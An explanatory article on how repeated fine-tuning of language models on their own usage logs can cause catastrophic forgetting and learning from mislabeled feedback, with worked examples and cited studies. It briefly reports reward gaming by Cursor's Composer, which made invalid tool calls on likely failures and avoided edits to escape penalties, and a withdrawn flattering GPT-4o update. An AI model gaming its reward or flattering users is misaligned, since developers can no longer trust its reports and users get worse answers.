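# How continual fine-tuning on logged data can degrade a model: catastrophic forgetting and label noise

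## How a model is repeatedly fine-tuned on its own logs

Continual fine-tuning on logged data means repeatedly training a language model on records of its own use. A company whose customers use such a model accumulates logs of what people asked, what the model answered, and what happened afterwards, such as a reply, an edit or a test result. These logs can supply the data for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data. The model may then get better at the work its users bring, but it may also get worse. Training on new material can erase abilities the model had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and the logs can contain bad answers labeled as good, which they call label noise. Since nobody can read millions of conversations, companies use automated curation, software that chooses, corrects or weights the training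 examples without a person checking each one. How far such curation can prevent the damage is still disputed.

Fine-tuning a model on its own logs is attractive because a model ordinarily stops learning when it is released, so it can repeat a mistake that a user has already corrected. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Good training data are also running short, as Wang, Su and colleagues point out in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026), while logs accumulate daily. Serving users now takes more computing power than training does, according to *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), which suggests how much conversation goes unused. Logs also record the behavior of real users, who are hard to simulate.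 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, a coding-software company that updates its Composer model as often as every five hours, argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a developer can simulate a computer far more easily than the person using it.

Intercom trained Apex, a model for its customer service assistant Fin, on its own interaction data, an arrangement it calls a flywheel. By Intercom's count, Fin resolves almost two million customer issues a week. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that one large gaming customer's share of resolved issues rose overnight from 68% to 75% with the new model. The training rewarded Apex for actually resolving customers' problems, according to VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*. Fin's product page credits the next version, Apex 2.0, with 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and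 16.5% fewer hallucinations (invented facts). These are Intercom's figures for its own product, and they cover only the job the model was trained for. Before Apex, Fin's core answers came from other companies' models, so presumably only Apex 2.0 could learn much from Apex's own conversations.

### One round, from log to release

Suppose a furniture shop uses an assistant of this sort. A customer asks whether she can return a mattress she has unwrapped, and the assistant replies that she has 30 days. The shop does not actually take back unwrapped mattresses, but the customer has no way of knowing that, so she writes "great, thanks" and leaves.

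The log now holds a query q, a response y and a follow-up F, which Wang and colleagues write as the triple (q, y, F). F may be empty because the user left. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) uses nearly the same triple, with the user's next turn in place of F, and cautions that a single turn may not be a reliable basis for a lasting change. The mattress record contains a question, an answer and a friendly reply, but not the returns policy.

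A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, then decides whether the logged output is good enough to learn from. Its decision serves as a label, the general term for any signal used in training to indicate the right output, such as a target answer, a yes or no, or a numerical reward. If the shop's judge is a rule that counts thanks as success, the mattress answer passes. Suppose the rule accepts 1,000 conversations this week and 900 of them were correct. The judge's precision is then 90%, and 100 wrong answers enter the training set with nothing to distinguish them from the correct ones. Developers often mix in some earlier material too, a practice called replay.

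The update changes the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how input becomes output. Training measures error with a loss, which for a language model is usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next piece of text. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. A gradient step calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. In symbols, w becomes w − η∇L, where ∇L is the slope of the loss and η, the learning rate, scales the change.

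Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies these steps to given answers. The shop feeds in the mattress question, uses the logged reply as the target and lowers the loss on it, which makes "you have 30 days" more probable the next time someone asks. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses answers that the model itself produces. Each answer receives a reward, and the steps make high-reward answers more likely and low-reward ones less likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, warns that the signal becomes too noisy if a lucky guess can get a higher reward. Outputs from the version of the model being trained are on-policy data. Logs from last month's version are off-policy and may record habits that the current version no longer has.

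Developers also need to know how much an update has changed the model's outputs, and KL divergence is the standard measure. For old output probabilities p and new ones q, it is the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible outputs, which is zero when p and q are identical. If the old model answered "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and the new one gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. A developer can add this number to the loss to penalize drift from the old model.

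LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also keeps an update small. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has almost 17 million entries. LoRA of rank 8 adds the product of two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together have about 65,000 trainable numbers. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to sticky notes in a cookbook, which can amend recipes but will not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

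Before release, the shop tests the new version on a fixed set of questions about returns and deliveries. A careful shop also tests everything else the assistant should still be able to do. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how industry keeps models up to date, recommends that every release depend on the risk of the model getting worse at any of these tasks, and that the old version be ready to restore. A version that passes goes into service, and its conversations become the log for the next round.

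In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran a cycle of this kind daily for up to a simulated year. A small model (0.6 or 1.7 billion weights) attempted 30 new tasks a day. A judge picked the attempts worth learning from, and at night a rank-8 LoRA adapter trained on them for at most 40 steps, with replay of the 150 most recent training examples. A fixed exam tracked the model's skill, but the updated model was used the next morning regardless of its score. Many cases in the results resembled that of the mattress customer. On τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test where the customer sees the conversation but not the company's database, 80% of the examples that one judge accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. That judge, a separate model, read the customers' reactions correctly, but the customers were wrong about whether the assistant had succeeded.

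### Why the loop might degrade the model

The loss of old abilities is a problem older than language models. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it got them all right, then trained it on the sums that involve a two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials on the twos, to 1% after five more, and to zero by 15 trials. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, also known as catastrophic forgetting. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned information in a different family of memory models. People also forget, but gradually. According to French, McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff all suspected that the cause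 was the single set of shared weights that also lets networks generalise. The wider problem is a trade-off between stability, which *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) defines as retaining performance on earlier tasks, and plasticity, the ability to learn from new data.

Applied to logs, the worry has four premises.

1. The new data differ from the old. The shop's logs concern returns and deliveries, whereas the model's original training covered arithmetic, law, French and much else.
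2. All the model's abilities share the same weights, so the gradient steps that lower the loss on mattress questions also move weights that arithmetic depends on.
3. The logs contain wrong labels, and some of them get past the judge.
4. Each round's model produces the next round's logs. An error that enters the weights tonight turns up in tomorrow's conversations, where another customer may be grateful for it.

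If the new data differ from the earlier training data and fine-tuning changes weights that old abilities depend on, those abilities erode. If wrong labels get into the training data, the model also learns errors, and since its output is used in the next round of training, the damage can build up. Repeated fine-tuning would then degrade a model unless something prevents it.

Recent experiments provide separate evidence of forgetting and of harm from label noise. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, on average across five configurations, models improved on the task they were trained on and got worse on the others. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports that corrupting 20% of a classification model's training labels lowered its accuracy by 3.4 points when the errors were random and by 7.4 points when they swapped easily confused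 categories. Errors from logs may well be the more harmful kind, because a model can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a similar question.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) comes closest to testing the whole argument. In its loop, a small model answered school mathematics problems and GPT-4o mini judged the answers. The error rate estimated from the judge's verdicts stayed near 3% in every round while the true rate swung between 14% and 32%, so anyone monitoring only the loop's own figures would have missed the problem. Fine-tuning made the small model worse with every teacher the researchers tried. The loop trained on the cases the judge had rejected, which were the hardest, and eventually broke the model's output format. Training on accepted answers carries a different risk, but the estimated error rate could be just as misleading.

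### Why it might not

A defender of the loop can grant all four premises as descriptions and still deny that they have to do harm.

The developer can control how much the training data differ from the old data. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) had a model generate text, then fine-tuned it on a new task with a KL penalty on that text. The total loss is the loss on the new task plus λ times the divergence on the generated text, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model's outputs on familiar material stable and leaves it free to change elsewhere. When they taught a one-billion-weight Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, forgetting on three science and general-knowledge tests almost disappeared. Marek and colleagues also dispute that stability and plasticity inherently conflict, arguing that a model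 with spare capacity can have both. They found an exception in models that long training has already filled close to capacity, which matters because small models with very long training are popular for being cheap to run.

RL needs similar protection against forgetting. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model can succeed at a task and later fail at it within a single training run. Replaying the model's own earlier successes raised the final score by 28.4 points in one setting but lowered it by 3.4 in another.

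Fine-tuning causes less forgetting when it changes the shared weights only slightly. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers taught a model to write code for FORM, a computer-algebra system, by training a number of weights equal to 0.5% of the total, and the model lost at most 2.6 points on three general tests. Lowering the learning rate during training also seems to help. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, one model scored 0.39 on an instruction-following test after a run with a shrinking rate and 0.15 after an equally long run with a constant rate, though this was a single comparison. Evidence conflicts on whether LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reduces forgetting. In one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with LoRA learned less and forgot more than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

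Wrong labels do no harm if the model is never trained on them. Wang and colleagues' system, UNO, discards uninformative feedback, groups similar conversations, and trains the answering model directly only on groups where the feedback is close to what the model would have predicted. On one set of tasks with simulated users, UNO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's benchmark score from 74.4 to 77.1, while plain supervised fine-tuning on data from the same pipeline lowered it to 70.0.

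A model trained on its own output can also improve. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a small model proposed programming tasks and an interpreter (the program that runs code) determined the right answers. The loop took very small training steps and accepted a round only if the model kept enough of its earlier skill. After five accepted rounds, the model passed 35 of 53 tasks on a final test, up from 26, with seven skills improving and one declining. One interpretation is that better models can write better material for the next round, so the feedback helps. However, an otherwise similar run with a fixed task generator did a little better, passing 40 of 53, and in a repeat the two scored about the same. The interpreter also supplied correct labels automatically, and the furniture shop has no equivalent source of labels.

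There would be much less reason to worry if a model could go through dozens of rounds of fine-tuning, guided by an automatic judge that had ordinary user logs but no access to true outcomes, without a fall in its real success rate or its score on a broad test of older abilities. Short runs cannot show this. Kongsilp's best judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and for two weeks it kept four of five lives close to the level of models whose judge had access to the true outcome. By day 60, they had fallen to the level of models that judged their own work.

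The models in Kongsilp's loop declined even though their lessons stayed clean, if scarce, which counts against the view that good filtering is enough. The strongest evidence against the optimistic view would be a decline despite accurate labels, cautious updates and thorough replay together. Kongsilp's loop doesn't provide that, because it replayed only recent lessons and used very small models. Evidence that these remedies work only where an interpreter or some other check supplies the right answer would be nearly as damaging to the optimistic view, because a log of customers' thanks doesn't supply it.

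## How wrong labels get into logged data

A log entry holds the request, the output and the user's next turn, and sometimes later events, such as a customer returning a mattress or a programmer deleting the suggested code. The developer has to write a rule that turns this record into a label, and every such rule mislabels some cases.

Code completion is a simple case. Cursor's Tab model suggests code while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or doesn't. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains the principle with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model should make one only when p is above 25%. Cursor trained Tab on a more elaborate version of this reward, and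 the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. But programmers sometimes accept code with a bug in it, and that code is then labelled as good. For Composer, Cursor also measures whether an edit persists in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up, which should catch some of those bugs.

Conversation is harder to label. Fin's help page defines a "confirmed resolution" as one where the customer indicates that the answer was satisfactory, and an "assumed resolution" as one where the customer leaves without asking for more help. In the Intercom forum thread *Is there a way to make FIN AI to not abruptly close*, a support lead explains that a reply like "ok thanks" can count as confirmation. Intercom uses these rules to count resolutions and may well train on something stricter. But a developer who used them to label training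 data would mark the mattress answer as successful whether the customer said thanks or just left.

Explicit ratings avoid some of this guesswork, but few people give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of the coding assistant Cider Chat, covered 372 users and about 36,000 turns. Users gave a thumbs up or down on roughly 200 of those turns, or 0.6%. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed language models, with some groups of requests attracting 10 to 30 times as many ratings per conversation as others. If two topics are equally common and one attracts ten times as many ratings, it supplies ten of every eleven labels.

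### What users' reactions leave out

Users usually say nothing about the answer they received. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify each follow-up message in 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real users and GPT models. About 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. When the researchers read a sample of 200 themselves, they found that about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer.

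A rule that accepts only explicit praise would therefore discard 99% of this log, which creates an incentive to count silence as success. Peng and colleagues used a rule between these two, relabeling a neutral case as positive if the user had praised an answer to a similar request within two turns. This added 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive set by 29%. They checked 20 cases and found that 90% supported the assumption behind the rule. If that rate holds for the rest, about 1,200 of the new labels are wrong, though 20 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

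Researchers also disagree about what counts as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated 34 WildChat conversations turn by turn and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second user turns. Their sample is small. They also count rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback, while the other study's classifier may have labeled such turns neutral. Depending on the definition, the same log could supply labels for a fifth of its turns or nearly all of them.

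Even when a dissatisfied user replies, the reply may not show it. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used 107 ChatGPT dialogues in which users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came right after such an answer. The researchers tested how well various methods could pick out those messages, using a score that averages precision over all cutoffs. Random guessing scores 17.8%, and the best method scored about 33%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% from the user's message alone and 20% when it was also given the assistant's answer, perhaps because it misclassified ordinary changes of topic as displeasure. These results suggest that much dissatisfaction doesn't show in the text, though a larger dataset might yield a better detector.

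Some labels are wrong because politeness hides dissatisfaction. "Thank you so much for trying" praises the effort, but a judge can mistake it for approval of the result. Kongsilp had a 32-billion-parameter model write thousands of reactions of specified kinds and then label them. The model labeled half of the politely unhappy reactions and half of the sarcastic ones as approval. A more accurate judge could presumably correct some of these mistakes.

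No reader can correct the label in the mattress case, because the customer is sincerely satisfied but wrong. The same is true of simulated customers who thank the model for failures they cannot see. This problem is likely common in real use too, since people often ask a model things they don't know.

Users may also dislike an answer that is correct. Peng and colleagues found 572 cases, about 0.3% of a dataset of 186,000, in which a user had complained about a justified refusal, such as a refusal to answer a dangerous question. They corrected those labels and trained a reward model, which scores outputs to train another model. The corrected reward model scored the refusal higher in 90.4% of test cases where refusing was right, compared with 28.5% for a version trained without the correction. On harmless requests, where the helpful answer was right, the uncorrected version was more accurate,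 at 97.0% compared with 72.0%. It had apparently learned to mark down refusals in general. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because a third version, which lacked both this correction and the extra positive labels, scored 39.7% on the refusal test.

Praise can be just as misleading. Liu and colleagues also studied LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a website where people compare chatbots. The requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many came from users who tried to get the model to break its rules and praised it when it did. Refusals were rare, which fits the small number of cases in the other study. They made up under 3% of responses and were about equally common whether the feedback was positive or negative. Perhaps so few wrong labels could do so much harm because the data contained few correctly labeled refusals to outweigh them.

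Some users give better ratings to responses that agree with them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by emphatically confirming a story of persecution. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a thumbs up more often than average. Users choose whether to rate, so this doesn't show that users in general prefer flattery. But developers who train a model on these ratings are training it on the preferences of the users who rate, and OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

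Developers can also introduce errors when they process the log. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call (a malformed instruction to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. Cursor now counts such examples as negative. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor had to change the reward to stop the number of edits from falling steeply.

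### What the log cannot show

Each request in a log has one answer, and the user reacts only to that answer. Nobody knows what the mattress customer would have said if the assistant had told her that the shop doesn't take back unwrapped mattresses. Researchers call this logged bandit feedback, after a gambler who learns the payout of only the slot machine he plays. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes such data as "both biased and incomplete" because the answers the old model favored are over-represented and feedback on answers it didn't give is missing.

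There is a standard correction for the bias. Suppose the old model gave the logged answer y to request x with probability p, and a new model h would give it with probability h(y|x). Multiplying the feedback on that answer, δ, by h(y|x)/p and averaging over the log gives an unbiased estimate of the feedback the new model would have received:

estimate = (1/n) Σ δᵢ · h(yᵢ|xᵢ)/pᵢ

Suppose the shop's assistant says "you have 30 days" in 95% of mattress conversations and "no returns once unwrapped" in 5%. The shop wants to know how customers would react to a version that gave each answer half the time. In 100 logged conversations, each of the 95 common answers gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and each of the five rare ones gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. The five rare answers carry half the total weight, so one unhappy customer among those conversations can change the result. Swaminathan and Joachims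 cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biased, and add a penalty for uncertain estimates. The problem is probably far worse for a language model whose replies are hundreds of words long, because any particular reply has a tiny probability and the ratios become extreme.

If the old assistant never gave the correct answer, the log contains no correct answer to reweight, and learning can remain suboptimal even with unlimited data. The correction also doesn't fix wrong verdicts like the mattress customer's, because δ measures user satisfaction in this framework and that customer was satisfied.

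Cursor avoids the mismatch between old and new models by replacing Tab quickly. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so the data stay on-policy. Tab still shows each programmer at most one suggestion at a time, and when it shows none, there is no reaction to learn from.

### Whether models can learn from user feedback

A complaint can supply some of the missing information, because users often explain what they wanted. Liu and colleagues tested whether these explanations help. They used GPT-4o mini to find feedback in the logs, and it did so poorly. According to their own annotations of whole conversations, 61% of the turns it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of the turns that did.

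They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, in several ways. One method, KTO, needs only a good or bad label for each answer, and they took these labels from users' reactions. In another, GPT-4o mini read the user's complaint and rewrote the answer that had caused it, and they trained the model to give the rewritten answer to the original request. For comparison, GPT-4o mini also answered requests from scratch without seeing any feedback. They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench.

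| Training on WildChat data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Users' verdicts (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| Answers rewritten in light of complaints | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |
| Fresh answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Fresh answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |

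The users' verdicts helped Mistral, which had very low initial scores, but did little for Vicuna. With verdicts from LMSYS, Mistral hardly improved on WildBench and Vicuna fell to 21.3. Rewriting answers in response to complaints gave the best scores on the easy test, but much worse scores on the hard test than ignoring the feedback did.

One likely reason is that a complaint often adds new information to the request. For example, a customer asks for a sofa, sees the suggestions and then says that her flat is tiny. An answer that suggests small sofas is right for her, but training the model to give that answer to her original request teaches it to assume a tiny flat. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely. Most of the improvement in the table probably comes from GPT-4o mini, a stronger model that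 wrote the answers in the last three rows. Only the KTO row shows the effect of the users' verdicts alone.

Peng and colleagues had more success with the same source of conversations. After filtering, they used the feedback to train a reward model, which scored new outputs that Llama 3.1 8B produced during its training. This raised Llama's average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, while scoring a fixed set of outputs in advance raised it only to 58.6. For a given amount of data, reward models also did better when the feedback came from more users. User feedback seems to contain a useful signal, but it needs cleaning and pooling across many people before a model can learn from it.

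### Random and systematic errors

Cleaning can correct some kinds of label error better than others. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) defines three kinds, where x is the example, y its true label and ỹ the label it received.

- Symmetric noise is random. Every label has the same probability ε of being wrong, and with K possible labels each wrong one is equally likely, at ε/(K − 1).
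- Class-conditional noise depends only on the true label, so P(ỹ | x, y) = P(ỹ | y). A careless annotator might call cats dogs more often than dogs cats, but no particular cat is harder than another.
- Instance-dependent noise depends on the example as well, and P(ỹ | x, y) doesn't simplify. A dark, blurry photograph of a dog is more likely to get the label "cat" than a clear one.

When a judge checks log entries only for success, each entry's true label is either success or failure. Let T be the share of successes that the judge accepts and F the share of failures it accepts. The judge then mislabels successes at a rate of 1 − T and failures at a rate of F. The noise is symmetric if these rates are equal, class-conditional if they differ but stay the same for every request, and instance-dependent if they vary between requests.

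Logs probably contain mostly instance-dependent noise, because the sources of error described above all depend on the request. A customer can tell immediately whether a password reset worked, but can't tell whether the assistant has described the shop's returns policy correctly. A correct refusal irritates users who wanted what was refused, so they may rate it badly. Researchers had studied instance-dependent noise least when *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) surveyed the field, because it is the hardest kind to model.

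Kongsilp's customer-service test shows how much the rates can vary. The same judge read the ends of 292 conversations with models that had not yet learned from any feedback. In the retail tasks, it accepted 50% of successes and 6% of failures. In the airline tasks, it accepted 6% of successes and 30% of failures, so a conversation it accepted was probably a failure. This may be partly because some airline tasks require the assistant to refuse what the customer wants. The judge accepted only 34 conversations in all, so the rates are rough.

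According to *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), noisy labels remain informative about the truth only if the two error rates add up to less than 1 for every kind of example. With the rates above, this means (1 − T) + F < 1, or equivalently T > F. The retail rates add up to 0.56, which meets the condition, while the airline rates add up to 1.24, which does not. A judge can meet the condition on average and still fail it for a whole category of requests.

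### How many accepted examples are correct

Even a judge with good error rates can produce a bad training set if the model usually fails. Suppose the model attempts N tasks and succeeds at a share s of them. The judge accepts sTN of the successes and (1 − s)FN of the failures. Precision, the share of accepted examples that are correct, is therefore

precision = sT / (sT + (1 − s)F)

With the retail rates, T = 0.5 and F = 0.06. A model that succeeds half the time gets a precision of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.03), or 89%. A model that succeeds a tenth of the time gets 0.05/(0.05 + 0.054), or 48%, so more than half of the examples it learns from are failures. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second model produces nine failures for every success, and the judge wrongly passes 6% of those failures.

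Dividing correct acceptances by wrong ones makes the relation plainer:

correct : wrong = s/(1 − s) × T/F

The judge affects precision only through the ratio of T, the share of successes it accepts, to F, the share of failures it accepts. That ratio is about 8 here, but it would have to be 81 to reach 90% precision with a model that succeeds 10% of the time. If the judge still accepted half of the successes, it could accept no more than about 0.6% of the failures, a tenth of its present rate. Stricter judging usually lowers T as well, so it improves precision only if F falls by a larger proportion.

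The formula also shows that precision can be high overall but low in one category. Suppose the shop's assistant gets 90% of 500 easy conversations right and 10% of 500 hard ones. The judge accepts 225 correct and 3 wrong answers from the easy half, and 25 correct and 27 wrong answers from the hard half. Overall precision is again 89%, but 27 of the 30 accepted wrong answers are to hard questions, the ones the shop most wants the model to learn.

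A stronger model produces cleaner training data because s is higher. That advantage disappears if its remaining failures are ones users can't detect, because F then rises too. At the airline rates, the judge's precision would be about 6% for a model that succeeds on a quarter of its tasks. If the developer trained on every conversation without using the judge, 25% of the examples would be correct.

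## What wrong labels do to a model in training

A model trained on data in which 90% of the answers are correct may be right more than 90% of the time, because it can learn what most examples have in common and ignore scattered mistakes. It may also be right less often, because it can learn a repeated mistake as if it were a rule.

### How a model learns from wrong targets

Neural networks can memorize wrong labels. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every picture in a training set a random label, and ordinary image networks still learned all the labels. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), by Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, found that networks first fit simple patterns shared by many examples and memorize the exceptions later. Language models seem to follow the same order. *Analyzing the Effect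 of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites an experiment by Tänzer and colleagues (2022) in which BERT, an early language model, fitted its noisy training data, then settled, and only later memorized the errors.

Suppose a furniture shop trains a model to answer yes or no to whether a customer can return an item, and a random 10% of the labels are wrong. With the usual loss, −log p, each example pulls the model toward its label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7, each correct label pulls toward the right answer with a strength of 0.3, and each wrong label pulls away from it with a strength of 0.7. Since 90% of the labels are correct, the average pull is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 toward the right answer and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 away from it. The model keeps improving until it gives the right answer a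 probability of 0.9, where both pulls equal 0.09.

At that point the right answer is still the model's first choice on every question, so a model that always gives its most probable answer makes no mistakes. A chatbot that picks answers in proportion to their probabilities would still be wrong a tenth of the time. The loss can fall further only if the model memorizes which examples have the unusual label, perhaps by their order numbers. Stopping training before this happens can therefore help, and some filters use the same effect.

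If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, the model's probability for the right answer settles at 1 − ε. With two possible labels, the right answer therefore leads only while ε is below 0.5. At 0.5 the labels contain no information, and above it the model learns the opposite of the truth. The limit is higher with more possible labels because the errors are split among several wrong ones. With K labels and evenly split errors, the right label stays ahead until ε reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten labels.

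Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel in this way. Suppose 100 of the shop's 1,000 accepted conversations contain a wrong answer. In 50 of those, customers are told they can return an unwrapped mattress, while only 10 conversations give the correct policy. Then 10% of all the labels are wrong, but 83% of the labels on this question are, so the model learns the wrong policy. It probably learns it early, since the wrong answer is itself a common pattern, so stopping training early won't prevent that. This fits the earlier finding that swapping easily confused categories reduced a classifier's accuracy about twice as much as random errors did. Zhu and colleagues (2022), also cited in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that BERT was robust to artificial label noise but performed substantially worse when the errors were realistic and depended on the example.

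### How much accuracy fine-tuned models lose

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million weights), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion) to judge whether a review was positive, answer questions about a passage, and translate English into French. The study corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels by reversing the label on a review, swapping in a random answer from the training data, or replacing a translation with an unrelated sentence. Separate runs kept the labels correct but put typing errors into about a tenth of the input words. The study scored every model on clean test data, using accuracy for reviews, word overlap for questions, and BLEU, a measure of similarity to a reference translation, for French.

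| Task and model | Clean | 20% wrong labels | 30% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels | Typing errors in 40% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| Reviews, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Reviews, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
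| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

Wrong labels in 40% of the examples lowered all nine scores, while typing errors changed seven of them by less than two points. A misspelled question with a correct answer still teaches the model that answer, and may prepare it for users who misspell things. This suggests that messy requests in logged data matter much less than wrong labels.

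Qwen2's accuracy on reviews fell the most, from 94.4% to 57.7%, which is close to guessing and worse than the 70.0% it scored before any fine-tuning. In practice, serious damage can start well below the theoretical limit of a 50% flip rate. At 40%, the right answer has only a 60 to 40 majority, and a model that has limited data and has begun to memorize can easily fail to learn the right answer from so small a margin.

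Some of the results are odd. Llama-2 scored higher on reviews with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, and much lower on questions at 30% than at 40%. GPT-2 improved by more than eight points on questions when the inputs contained typing errors. Variation between runs may explain these results, since the researchers repeated only one of the scored settings, Llama-2 on reviews at 40%, with other random seeds.

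The two larger models lost only about two points on translation, where each wrong answer was a different unrelated sentence, so there was no wrong rule to learn. But the wrong answers to questions were also random, and Qwen2 still lost 18 points, so scattered errors can degrade a model too. LoRA does not reliably protect a model from learning them. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that methods of this kind resisted label noise better than ordinary fine-tuning, but GPT-2, with 40% of the review labels flipped, scored 73.9% with LoRA and 75.5% without it.

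### When a wrong label matters in reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every target in the training set, including answers it would never have written, while RL can only reinforce answers the model produces. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which most of the studies below use, the model answers the same question several times and the judge gives each answer a reward, usually 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, their advantages are about +1.73 and −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

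Suppose the answer key for a sum gives 41 instead of the correct 42. If the model never answers 41, all its attempts earn a reward of 0 and it learns nothing from the question. If it sometimes answers 41, training reinforces that answer and discourages 42. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call the harmless kind of wrong label inactive and the harmful kind active.

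Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and corrupted between 10% and 90% of the labels. For inactive noise, they replaced the correct answer with text the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they replaced it during training with a wrong answer the model had just given. They also tested a remedy called Online Label Refinement (OLR), which relies on the model's early progress. At first, accuracy on the mislabeled problems rises almost as fast as on the others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them and what it learns from correct labels carries over.

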